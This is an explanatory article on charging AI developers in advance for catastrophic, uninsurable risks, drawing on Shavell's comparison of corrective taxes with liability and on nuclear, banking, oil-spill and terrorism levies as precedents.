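# Charging AI Developers in Advance for Catastrophic Risks That Cannot Be Insured

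## What is an upfront charge for AI catastrophe risk?

An upfront charge for AI catastrophe risk is a payment that a developer of advanced artificial intelligence would owe when it takes a risk with other people's lives or property, whether or not harm follows. Economists call this an *ex ante* charge, as opposed to *ex post* liability, which is the duty to pay damages once harm has happened. Proposals for such a charge concern disasters so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. They are based on an idea that economists first worked out for problems such as factory smoke.

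### External costs and expected harm

Someone who drives to work weighs the fuel and time against the convenience but gives little thought to the exhaust, because other people breathe most of it. Economists call this harm an external cost, or externality, because it falls on third parties who are not compensated, and the price of the activity does not reflect it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the standard remedy to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used industrial smoke as one of his examples. The government taxes each unit of an activity by the amount of harm that one more unit does to others. People then continue the activity only when it is worth more to them than its total cost, including the harm to others. Such a tax or fee is called a Pigouvian charge, and a petrol tax is a rough example.

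Driving also shows the limits of a simple tax. Two similar cars that burn a litre of petrol do about the same damage to the air, but if one driver is texting, that car is more dangerous to pedestrians. Both drivers still pay the same tax. This is a flat charge, meaning that it depends only on the amount of an activity. A risk-rated charge falls when the payer takes more care. For crashes, the law mostly relies on damages instead. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, used the comparison in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A driver who expects to pay for any injury has a reason to skip needless trips and watch the road, and no official has to decide beforehand how much care is enough.

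A crash may never happen, so the driver imposes an expected harm on others. This is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, added up as p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + …, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities and H₁, H₂ and so on are the sizes. On AXRP, Weil imagined an AI system that might cause either of two disasters. The smaller, with a probability of one in 10,000, would kill a million people, and the larger, with a probability of one in a million, would wipe out humanity. The smaller disaster contributes 100 expected deaths. Extinction, with about eight billion people alive, contributes 8,000, although it is a hundred times less likely. A small chance of a very large loss is called a tail risk, and in a sum like this one it accounts for most of the expected harm. Observers could learn little about either probability from years without an accident.

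In another of Weil's examples, a company has an even chance of making $100 billion from a system that carries a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth about $50 billion to the company, because its owners' own stake in the world's survival, divided by a million, reduces this figure very little. US agencies value a small reduction in the risk of death at roughly $10 million per death avoided, the "value of a statistical life". The expected loss to people now living is $80 billion at that rate. The comparison leaves out the gains to customers and the loss to future generations, but a company that had to pay the $80 billion beforehand would turn down a gamble it would otherwise take.

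### Where damages and insurance run out

If courts could always make the developer pay, the threat of damages might be enough without an upfront charge. Weil calls harm "practically non-compensable" when courts cannot do this. Extinction is one example, because it would leave nobody to sue. Another is a disaster that disrupts society so badly that the legal system stops working. The category also includes catastrophes that courts would survive but that no defendant or insurer could pay for, such as a million deaths. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when a court could award more than its assets and insurance can cover.

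Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) whether the leading AI developers could survive a liability of $20 billion. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily and that many of the startups could not. He thought Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was then valued at about $60 billion, might manage by raising more money.

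Those finances have changed a good deal since. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration document that a US company submits before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. A $20 billion judgment would probably no longer bankrupt it. But a million deaths at $10 million each would come to $10 trillion, about 76 times that cash. Courts tend to award less per death than the agencies' figure, but even a tenth of it would bring the total to $1 trillion. Developers can now pay larger judgments than before, but a large enough catastrophe would still leave them judgment-proof.

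Trout doubts that judgment-proofness is the main thing distorting developers' choices, and gives more weight to pressures such as the race for market share. But he chose $20 billion because he thought it was the most that commercial insurance could cover, so his doubt is less relevant to disasters hundreds of times larger. He suggests that the government could charge premiums itself for disasters that commercial insurers cannot cover. He notes that for extinction risk, these premiums would no longer be meant as insurance and would amount to a Pigouvian tax.

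Insurance increases the amount a company can pay, but not by much on this scale. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that policy limits tend to be around $10 billion at most, which covers about 1,000 deaths at the agencies' rate. His paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion, and he considers the true figure an open question. Trout puts the largest single policies, including those for airlines and nuclear operators, in the low billions. A company with several policies may have coverage in the low tens of billions, though he estimates that the total is certainly no more than $20 billion. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which must also cover all the other risks they insure. The institute LawAI explains that capital limits how much risk insurers can bear, and that volatile losses require them to hold more capital in reserve.

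AI developers cannot buy anything close to those maximums. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), written for the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a press report that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Specialist AI policies for other businesses cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Cover is limited partly because insurers pool losses that mostly strike one customer at a time, and a fault in a widely used AI model could strike thousands at once.

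Insurers are also excluding AI from ordinary business policies. A standard exclusion for generative AI in US general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. According to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, the exclusions were still spreading in November, including into professional liability cover. Some of this is precaution; AIG, for example, obtained the right to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to use that right. The loss of cover may also be temporary, since insurers excluded computer-related losses from general policies before building a separate market for them.

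Catastrophic risks are harder to bring back under insurance coverage. Trout notes that existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would apply to several of the disasters that people fear from AI. Anthropic says in its S-1 that one insurer, or the insurance industry as a whole, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the statement is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is. However, Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers' *Anthropic’s IPO filing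 admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

From here on, "uninsurable harm" means a loss that neither insurance nor a court judgment could cover, because it is too large or does too much damage to courts and markets. An upfront charge is meant to make developers bear the expected cost of such harm while they can still pay and someone can still collect.

### Fees, taxes and contributions to a fund

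The charge can be a fee, a tax or a contribution to a fund. A fee is charged for a particular risky act. For example, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay a fee for every sufficiently large training run, the computation that produces a new model. A tax is charged on a measured quantity, such as computing power or electricity, and the payer gets nothing specific in return. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments" to government. A contribution to a fund is money that the law sets aside for a stated purpose, such as compensating victims or paying for safety research.

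In practice the labels overlap. Trout describes his fee as the price of government insurance and also, "from another angle", as a Pigouvian tax. A legislature can also pay tax proceeds into a fund, as the United States does with fuel taxes for highways.

A developer's behaviour depends less on what the charge is called than on how the developer can reduce it. If the charge depends only on computing power, a developer can lower it only by using less computing power. A laboratory that spends heavily on safety then pays as much as one that uses the same computing power and spends nothing on safety. A risk-rated charge would reward the safety spending. Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, objected to a simple tax on AI for this reason. He told AXRP that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous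 they are. He would rather tax misalignment, the failure of a system to pursue the goals its makers intended, than AI in general.

An upfront charge for catastrophe risk has a different purpose from most of what politicians and economists call an "AI tax". Faivre and Cen separate taxes that change behaviour from taxes that raise revenue or redistribute income, and much of the current debate is about the second kind. Governments that tax wages could lose revenue when software replaces employees, which is one reason for proposals to tax robots or tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Other proposals would distribute the industry's gains. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. Under a "windfall clause", a company would promise to give away part of any extraordinary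 profits.

These taxes succeed as long as they keep raising money, whereas a charge for risk succeeds when receipts fall because developers have made their systems safer or decided not to build the most dangerous ones. Profits are also a poor guide to danger. A profits tax would charge a developer heavily for a safe, popular product and nothing for a reckless project that had not yet earned anything. One levy can serve both purposes to some degree, since a tax on computing power meant to fund retraining for workers would also discourage a few large training runs. But its rate would be set to meet a budget, without any need to estimate the odds of a disaster.

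### The missing probability

A charge for risk depends on the odds of a catastrophe. Car insurers can estimate the odds of a crash from past crashes, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind at issue. Even for ordinary AI losses, the record gives insurers little basis for setting premiums. Allen compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and concludes that a premium based on such a range is a guess.

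Carbon taxes face a milder version of the problem. Economists disagree about how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does, but they agree on the unit, and officials can measure how much a company emits. There is no agreed unit for measuring the danger from AI. Faivre and Cen cite research showing that corrective taxes work badly when officials cannot estimate the social cost or cannot make the tax depend on everything that affects the expected harm. Both problems are unusually serious for AI.

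Weil thinks the difficulty is serious enough to favour another tool, extra damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. He argued on AXRP that regulators cannot currently judge how risky a system is before its release, and that if they could, they might simply permit or forbid it. He allowed that a tax could still be useful in that case, because the system's benefits would remain uncertain. Under a charge, a developer can go ahead when it expects the gains to exceed the harm, so the regulator has to estimate the risk but not the benefits.

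A fee on a training run would have to be based on an estimate of the risk that the run adds, and whoever set the fee would have to defend that estimate to the company paying it. Existing estimates are often much broader. In September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning, one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent, which prompted Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). That figure is one person's judgement about AI as a whole, and the risk added by a single run could be thousands of times smaller.

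Expected harm is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so any error in the probability causes a proportional error in the charge. If only extinction is counted, and each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one in a million chance implies a charge of $80 billion, as in Weil's example. At one in a billion, the charge is $80 million, which is negligible for a company with $131 billion on hand. At one in a thousand, it is $80 trillion, more than any company could pay.

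## Why charge before the harm when courts can award damages after it?

Courts can award damages without knowing how likely a catastrophe was, because they only have to measure harm that has already happened. Setting an upfront charge requires estimating that probability, so the case for one depends on how poorly damages work for catastrophic risks.

Damages awarded after the harm can work very badly for catastrophic risks, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a project with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the cost of a million deaths at the rate US agencies use. The expected harm is $10 billion. But a court could take at most $100 billion if the disaster happened, so the developer's expected liability is at most $0.1 billion. It has no financial reason to care about the other 99 percent of the expected harm.

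*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, compares taxes with damages and uses a short mathematical model to show when each works better. The *American Economic Review* published it in 2011. The model is about firms that escape lawsuits, but much of it also applies to firms that run out of money.

### Firms that differ in how dangerous they are

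In the model, x is how much of a risky activity a firm carries out, such as the amount of oil it ships or the number of AI projects it runs. The firm's benefit is b(x), and each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before. Each unit also causes expected harm y, which varies from firm to firm. Society gains b(x) − xy, so a firm should expand until the benefit of one more unit, b′(x), has fallen to y, which happens at a lower x for more dangerous firms.

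Now suppose the government cannot observe y and taxes every unit at the same rate t. Each firm maximises b(x) − tx, so it expands until b′(x) = t. A firm's y does not affect this choice, so all firms choose the same x. Society's average gain is then b(x) − xE(y), where E(y) is the mean expected harm per unit across all firms. This is largest when b′(x) = E(y), so the best flat tax is E(y).

Even the best flat tax is too high or too low for most firms. Suppose a rival's projects carry only a one in 10,000 chance of the same disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion for each of the developer's projects and $1 billion for each of the rival's, so the best flat tax is $5.5 billion per project. The rival would turn down a project worth $3 billion, even though its expected harm is only $1 billion. The developer would accept a project worth $7 billion and impose $10 billion of expected harm on everyone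 else.

Under liability, a firm pays for the harm only if someone sues, which happens with probability p. Victims may not sue because they can't trace the harm to the firm, or because their losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. The firm's expected payment per unit is py, and it expands until b′(x) = py. A dangerous firm therefore does less than a safe one, and no official has to know y. But every firm does too much, because it expects to pay for only a fraction p of the harm.

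If p is zero, as it would be for extinction, liability has no effect and the tax is better. If p is one, liability works perfectly. Shavell shows that results under liability improve steadily as p rises, so liability must be better than the tax above some threshold. He does not give a value for the threshold, which depends on how much firms differ.

Suppose each extra project adds less benefit than the last by a constant amount, so that the loss from a wrong price is proportional to the square of the error. The two developers have expected harms of $10 billion and $1 billion, so a flat tax of $5.5 billion is wrong by $4.5 billion for each, which gives an average squared error of 20.25. Liability is wrong by (1 − p) × $10 billion for the first developer and (1 − p) × $1 billion for its rival, which gives an average squared error of 50.5 × (1 − p)². Liability therefore has the smaller error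 when p is above about 0.37. If the expected harms were $5 billion and $6 billion, a flat tax would be nearly right for both developers, and liability would have the smaller error only if p were above about 0.91.

A government can also use both tools. Shavell lets courts award any fraction of the harm and finds that awarding all of it works best alongside a tax. If courts awarded less, the government could raise the awards and cut the tax so that a moderately dangerous firm paid the same total. Safer firms would then pay less and more dangerous firms would pay more, so each firm's payment would be closer to the harm it causes. The tax stays above zero to make up for harms that nobody sues over, but under a fairly general condition on b(x) it is lower than E(y).

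### Firms that can take precautions

A shipping company can make its tankers safer by training the crew or installing sonar. In another version of the model, all firms are alike, and each can spend an amount e per unit on precautions, which lowers the expected harm to y(e). The total cost of each unit to society is y(e) + e. This is lowest when the last dollar spent on precautions prevents one dollar of expected harm, or y′(e) = −1.

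Shavell assumes that officials cannot take precautions into account, either because checking them costs too much or because firms choose them after paying the tax. A firm then owes the same tax whether or not it is careful, so it spends nothing on care. The best available tax is y(0), the expected harm from a careless firm. This tax corrects the amount of activity but not the lack of care, so oil companies would ship the amount of oil that is right for needlessly dangerous tankers.

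Liability gives firms some reason to be careful. A firm chooses its spending on care, e, to minimise py(e) + e, where y(e) is the expected harm and p is the share of that harm the firm expects to pay for. It stops spending when py′(e) = −1. If p is one half, the last dollar it spends prevents two dollars of expected harm, and it skips every precaution that prevents less than that per dollar. The firm therefore takes too little care, and it also does too much of the activity. Liability again works better than the tax only when p is above a threshold.

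The best combination is full liability plus a tax of (1 − p)y. A firm then expects to pay py in damages and (1 − p)y in tax, a total of y, so it chooses the right amount of activity for its level of danger. But the tax leaves firms exactly as careful as they would be under damages alone, because officials calculate y from the care they expect firms in general to take, and no firm can lower its own tax by taking more. If p were 0.01, a firm would buy only those precautions that prevented at least $100 of expected harm for every dollar spent.

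Shavell suspects that taxes are the better tool for pollution of the air or of large bodies of water, because the harm depends mostly on the quantity released and victims can rarely prove whose emissions hurt them. He prefers liability for most other hazards. The danger from a crane on a building site, for example, depends on the crane and on how many people walk past, which would be hard to reflect in a tax.

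The danger of AI projects varies widely, as it does with cranes, and Weil opposed a simple tax on AI for this reason. But victims could recover little in damages, at least in the largest disasters, which is also a problem with pollution. Shavell's general preference for liability does not settle how to handle a hazard with both features.

### When the firm cannot pay

If a project caused $10 trillion in harm and the courts still worked, many people would sue, but there would be only $100 billion to collect. Shavell explains in a footnote that limited assets weaken a tax less than they weaken liability, because a firm can often pay for the expected harm in full when it could not pay for the actual harm. He leaves limited assets out of the formal model for simplicity.

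Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, imagines a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million in harm. The firm could pay only a tenth of the damages, but it could easily pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm.

Shavell (2011) proves the point more generally in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution*. Let a be the firm's assets and h the harm, which may be larger or smaller than a. A court can collect only the smaller of the two, so expected liability is E[min(a, h)]. A tax set at the expected harm is also limited by the firm's assets, so the firm pays min(a, E(h)), which is always more than its expected liability. If the firm can afford E(h), the tax covers all of the expected harm, while damages leave out any harm above a. If the firm cannot afford E(h), the tax takes all its assets, while damages would do so only after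 accidents whose harm is at least a. For the developer in the example, the tax is $10 billion and expected liability is $0.1 billion.

Limited assets might seem to be just another reason for a low p. The developer would pay 1 percent of the harm, so its incentives are the same as if it could pay in full but victims sued only one time in a hundred. On that reading, p is 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.37, and even a crude flat tax would control the developer's amount of activity better than damages would. The best combination would be full liability plus a charge of 0.99 × $10 billion, or $9.9 billion.

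The comparison works for a single disaster of known size, but the two problems are different in other ways. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that economists had used the same terms for both and propose to separate them. If firms merely escape lawsuits, courts can make up for it with larger awards. When victims sue half the time, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. That does not help when the firm cannot pay even the ordinary damages. (Weil's proposal for extra damages after near misses tries to avoid this obstacle by collecting the money in smaller cases, which the firm can afford.)

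Limited assets also remove the reason to make a disaster smaller, as Weil noted. If the developer reduced the harm to $1 trillion, the expected harm would fall by $9 billion, but the developer would save nothing in damages.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) distinguishes two mistakes that a firm makes when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Its example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility could lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that it should not. Once the plant is running, the utility may also spend too little on safety.

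He also compares two legal rules in that paper. Under strict liability, which the tax model assumes, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under the negligence rule, which is more common, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because taking enough care frees it from damages. Suppose the developer could halve the risk, to one in 2,000, by spending $2 billion on a precaution, and that courts required the precaution. The spending would be worthwhile only for a firm with at least $4 trillion at stake under strict liability, or $2 trillion under negligence. The developer has $100 billion, so it would skip the precaution under either rule.

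Shavell objects to the simple response of banning the activity for any firm that could not pay for the worst outcome, because a ban would shut out firms that are able and willing to pay for the expected harm. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of up to several million dollars but has expected losses of about $100,000. An owner who would gladly pay $100,000 to run the plant might not have $2 million. The objection is stronger for AI catastrophes, since a rule requiring $10 trillion in assets would amount to a ban. A developer charged $10 billion could still go ahead with a project worth more than that.

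### A charge that responds to safety

The $2 billion precaution would cut the expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion, a net gain to society of $3 billion. Under liability, it would cut the developer's expected payment by only $50 million, from $100 million to $50 million. Shavell points out that a firm facing possible bankruptcy has a small extra reason to spend on safety, since a court might take the money anyway. With the odds of a catastrophe at one in 2,000, this adds about $1 million to the developer's benefit from the precaution.

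Under a flat charge of $10 billion, the precaution would save the developer nothing. An accurate risk-rated charge would fall by $5 billion if the developer took the precaution, so the developer would spend the $2 billion on it. The table shows the result of each policy used alone, assuming that the project is worth $8 billion to the developer and counting the developer's profit as the only benefit.

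| Policy | Payment without the precaution | Payment with it | Saving from the precaution | What the developer does | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion | Goes ahead without the precaution | −$2 billion |
| Flat charge | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 | Drops the project | $0 |
| Accurate risk-rated charge | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Goes ahead with the precaution | +$1 billion |

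The flat charge does some good here by stopping a project that would otherwise go ahead in its dangerous form. But it also stops the safe form, which was worth having. A lower flat charge would not solve the problem. If officials assumed that developers would be careful and charged $5 billion, the developer would pay the charge, skip the precaution and keep $3 billion, while society lost $2 billion.

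Research on compulsory insurance reached a similar result. In the 1986 model, firms that must buy full insurance take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and adjust the premium. If insurers cannot, firms take no care, because the policy covers their full liability and the premium never changes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot.

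A flat charge is less harmful than a flat premium as long as the developer remains liable. The developer still has $100 billion to lose in an accident, which gives it a strong reason to avoid accidents it could pay for. But if the flat charge also buys government cover for the developer's own liability, as it might under Trout's idea of a fee that works as an insurance premium, the developer could have less reason to be careful than it had before the charge.

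If developers remain liable, the charge should apply only to the part of each possible loss that damages would not reach. The longer 2011 article warns that a firm subject to both a full tax and strict liability would pay twice for the same harm, and might give up activities that are worth their risks. In the example, the overlap is only $0.1 billion out of $10.1 billion, but it would be much larger for ordinary accidents. If a project might cause $1 billion in damage and the victims were sure to sue, the developer could pay them in full, leaving nothing to charge for. For the $10 trillion disaster, the charge would be $9.9 billion without the precaution and $4.95 billion with it.

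This goes further than Shavell's formula, in which the top-up stays the same however careful a firm is, because he assumes officials cannot observe care. He relaxes that assumption in the longer article, where the tax can depend on some of the factors that affect the danger. Officials should add another factor whenever the better incentives are worth more than the cost of measuring it. By that test, checking whether the developer had taken the $2 billion precaution would be worthwhile if it cost less than $3 billion, the net gain to society. There is less to gain from such checks when damages cover most of the harm, because firms already have a good reason to be careful, than when damages cover 1 percent and almost all of the incentive has to come from the charge.

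The rating would not have to be exact. The developer would take the precaution as long as doing so cut its charge by more than about $2 billion, so officials could credit the precaution with less than half of its true effect and the developer would still make the right decision. Overrating a precaution is harder to notice than underrating it. If the formula took $5 billion off the charge for a precaution that did nothing, the developer would still spend $2 billion on it, and the project would be as dangerous as before.

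## Have other dangerous activities been charged for their catastrophic risk?

Governments have used formulas like this for decades. The United States has charged nuclear plants, banks and oil companies for the risk of disasters, and it can charge insurance customers after a terrorist attack. The euro area charges banks in a similar way. Most of these levies depend on the size of a business rather than its precautions, and none raises enough to cover the worst loss its industry could cause.

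### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because an accident could lead to claims far beyond what insurers would cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Plant owners had to buy private insurance, which then went up to $60 million, and the federal government promised another $500 million. The law limited total liability to $560 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

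In return for the federal promise, owners paid an indemnity fee of $30 a year for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce. The rate still appears in NRC's *§ 140.7 Fees*, with lower rates, down to $6, for reactors with more private cover. Unit 2 at Indian Point, north of New York City, could produce 3,216 megawatts of heat, so its full fee would be $96,480 a year. That would be a fair price for $500 million of cover if an accident used up all of it about once in 5,200 years.

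The fee ignored almost everything that makes one reactor more dangerous than another. Unit 2 at Nine Mile Point, in a rural part of New York State, is about 8 percent more powerful than the Indian Point unit, so its full fee would be about 8 percent higher. The draft report compares the worst accidents in the owners' risk studies. The worst accident at Indian Point would cost $42.2 billion and has a chance of about one in 1.5 million each year. The worst at Nine Mile Point would cost $10.9 billion and has a chance of about one in 150,000. The expected cost is therefore about $27,000 a year at Indian Point and $74,000, or 2.7 times as much, at Nine Mile Point. These figures cover only the most severe accident in each study, and only economic losses outside the plant. Trout points out that an owner could reduce the fee only by choosing a less powerful reactor at the design stage.

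In 1975 Congress began replacing federal cover for nuclear accidents with the industry's own money, and by the end of 1982 large operating reactors no longer had federal cover. Their operators still owe a token fee of at least $100 a year, and collecting $100 costs the NRC about $45.

Owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Per dollar of cover, that is about 11 times the old federal fee, though an accident is more likely to use up the first $500 million of cover than the next.

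Nuclear liability premiums depend partly on safety. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells the cover, bases each premium on the reactor's design, size, location and operating record, with credits or charges for the record. Size and location usually matter most. The pool also holds about 75 percent of each premium in reserve for ten years and then refunds part of it. In 2018 it returned 92 percent of the reserve from 2008. But the refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so an owner's own good record does little to increase its refund.

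If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, every reactor owner must help pay, wherever the accident happened. This deferred premium has the same maximum for every reactor, about $158 million, and US federal regulations (eCFR) limit the annual instalments to $24.7 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme and a 5 percent surcharge, the first $500 million of cover and the deferred premiums together come to about $16.3 billion, the total given in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

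A severe accident could cost much more than that. The owners' studies estimate that the worst case would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion, depending on the plant. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage, about 12 times the American total. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest. Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on liability gives owners less financial reason to prevent the largest releases of radiation.

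It is hard to tell whether any of these payments made reactors safer. No US accident has caused public damage above the first layer of insurance. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. Later that year, utilities set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. Each had a stake in the others' safety, both because of the deferred premium and because they feared another accident would turn the public against the whole industry. The changes after Fukushima are easier to trace. The disaster did not lead the American insurance pool to change its premiums, but the NRC ordered plants to add water gauges to their fuel pools and those with reactors similar to Fukushima's to install more reliable vents.

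### Banks

Bank levies come closest to a risk-rated charge. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays insured depositors when a US bank fails, using money it collects from banks. It first charged banks a flat rate of about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, according to an FDIC staff history. After a wave of failures in the 1980s drained its fund, Congress required rates based on risk, which started in 1993.

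By law, the FDIC must consider the probability that a bank will cause a loss to the fund, the likely size of the loss and the fund's need for revenue. The first two determine the bank's expected harm to the fund. In 2009 the FDIC set rates from 7 cents per $100 for the safest banks to 77.5 cents for the riskiest. For most small banks, the FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) replaced broad risk categories with a statistical model of the odds that a bank will fail within three years. Government examiners' ratings set upper and lower limits on the resulting rate. Compliance Alliance reports that in 2026 the FDIC proposed a discount of up to 1 cent per $100 for banks that prepare for an orderly failure.

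The need for revenue can raise deposit insurance rates even when banks are no riskier. Mitchell (2022), in *Final Rule on Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates*, recommended raising all rates by two basis points from 2023 to help the deposit insurance fund reach its legal minimum on time. That minimum is 1.35 percent of insured deposits, and the FDIC's longer-term target is 2 percent (regreport.info, *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund*, 2025).

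At the end of 2025 the fund held $153.9 billion, or 1.42 percent of insured deposits, and was collecting about $3 billion a quarter, according to Gentry's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*. Those collections come to about 11 cents a year per $100 of insured deposits. The fund had grown to $157.5 billion by the end of March 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), and reached 1.48 percent of insured deposits in the next quarter.

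A fund of this size can handle ordinary bank failures but not always a crisis. The FDIC's fund ended 2009 about $21 billion in deficit, and the agency made banks pay three years of charges in advance. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, it imposed an extra charge on banks with large uninsured deposits. In December 2025 it cut one instalment of that charge from 3.36 to 2.97 basis points to avoid collecting too much, according to PolicyRisk's *FDIC Trims Bank Assessment Fees to Avoid Overcharging After Failures*.

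The euro area's Single Resolution Fund, which helps to wind down failing banks, took contributions from 2016 to 2023 and reached about €78 billion. Its formula takes a bank's share of all banks' liabilities, excluding capital and insured deposits, and multiplies it by a risk factor between 0.8 and 1.5. The riskiest bank therefore pays less than twice as much as the safest bank of the same size. In 2024 the fund's managers collected no regular contributions because the fund had reached its target of 1 percent of insured deposits, so a bank that took more risk that year paid nothing extra. A charge meant to change behaviour would have to continue after the fund was full.

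The best evidence on behaviour comes from separate taxes on bank borrowing that many European countries introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Can Taxes Tame the Banks?*, Michael Devereux, Niels Johannesen and John Vella found that the taxes led banks to borrow less but also to move into riskier assets. For banks that already had plenty of capital, the fall in borrowing mattered more, so they became safer overall. For weakly capitalised banks, which were the most dangerous, the two effects cancelled out and the taxes made them no safer.

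### Oil spills and terrorism

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for cleanup and damage when the company responsible is unknown or does not pay. Its main source of money has been a tax on crude oil received at US refineries and on imported petroleum products. The rate was 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and 9 cents from 2017 to 2025, when it was about 0.1 percent of the price of an $80 barrel. The tax is the same however safe the tanker is, a defect Shavell described in his own tanker example.

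Congress originally let the fund spend up to $1 billion on a single spill. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP about $65 billion, including penalties, and the public avoided most of that bill because BP was rich enough to pay it. Tankers became safer after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but the Act also required double hulls and made shipowners liable for more of the damage. The tax is unlikely to have caused the improvement, because it was the same whatever kind of hull a tanker had.

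For terrorism insurance, by contrast, the government collects money only after an attack. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after 11 September 2001. Several companies left the nuclear pool, for example, and it had to limit its terrorism cover to one amount shared by all its customers. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government now pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible equal to 20 percent of the insurer's annual premiums for the types of policy covered. Insurers and the government together pay for at most $100 billion of losses a year.

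The government charges nothing for this promise in advance. After an attack, the Treasury would recover some or all of its payments through a surcharge on commercial property and liability policies. Where the law requires recovery, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of the amount due for recovery. The Treasury has never had to pay a claim, so the surcharge is untested. Building owners who paid for better security would not get a lower surcharge rate. Any reward for security has to come from the insurers, who bear the deductible and a fifth of the losses above it.

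| Levy | What is charged | Is it lower for safer payers? | Money available | A severe loss for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early nuclear indemnity fee | $30 a year per 1,000 kilowatts of heat | No | $500 million from the government, plus private insurance | $6 billion to $57 billion in US plants' own studies |
| Nuclear deferred premium | Up to about $158 million per reactor, after an accident | No | About $16.3 billion, including private insurance | More than $200 billion at Fukushima |
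| US deposit insurance | About 11 cents a year per $100 of insured deposits, on average | Yes | $157.5 billion in March 2026 | A fund deficit of about $21 billion at the end of 2009 |
| Single Resolution Fund | A share based on size, multiplied by 0.8 to 1.5 | Partly | About €78 billion | Hundreds of billions of euros in state aid after 2008 |
| Oil spill tax | 9 cents a barrel from 2017 to 2025 | No | $1 billion per spill under the original limit | About $65 billion for Deepwater Horizon |
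| Terrorism reinsurance | A surcharge on insurance policies, after an attack | No | Up to $100 billion a year | More than $30 billion in insured losses in September 2001 |

### A price on dangerous virus research

The closest precedent for a charge on AI developers is a proposal that no government has adopted. In 2012, research groups reported that they had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters of this gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities, hoped it would help scientists monitor the virus and develop vaccines. Critics feared that an accident or a malicious user could start the pandemic it was meant to prevent. The US government paused its funding for such experiments in 2014 and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The study quantified the risk of an accident but could describe the benefits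 only in words.

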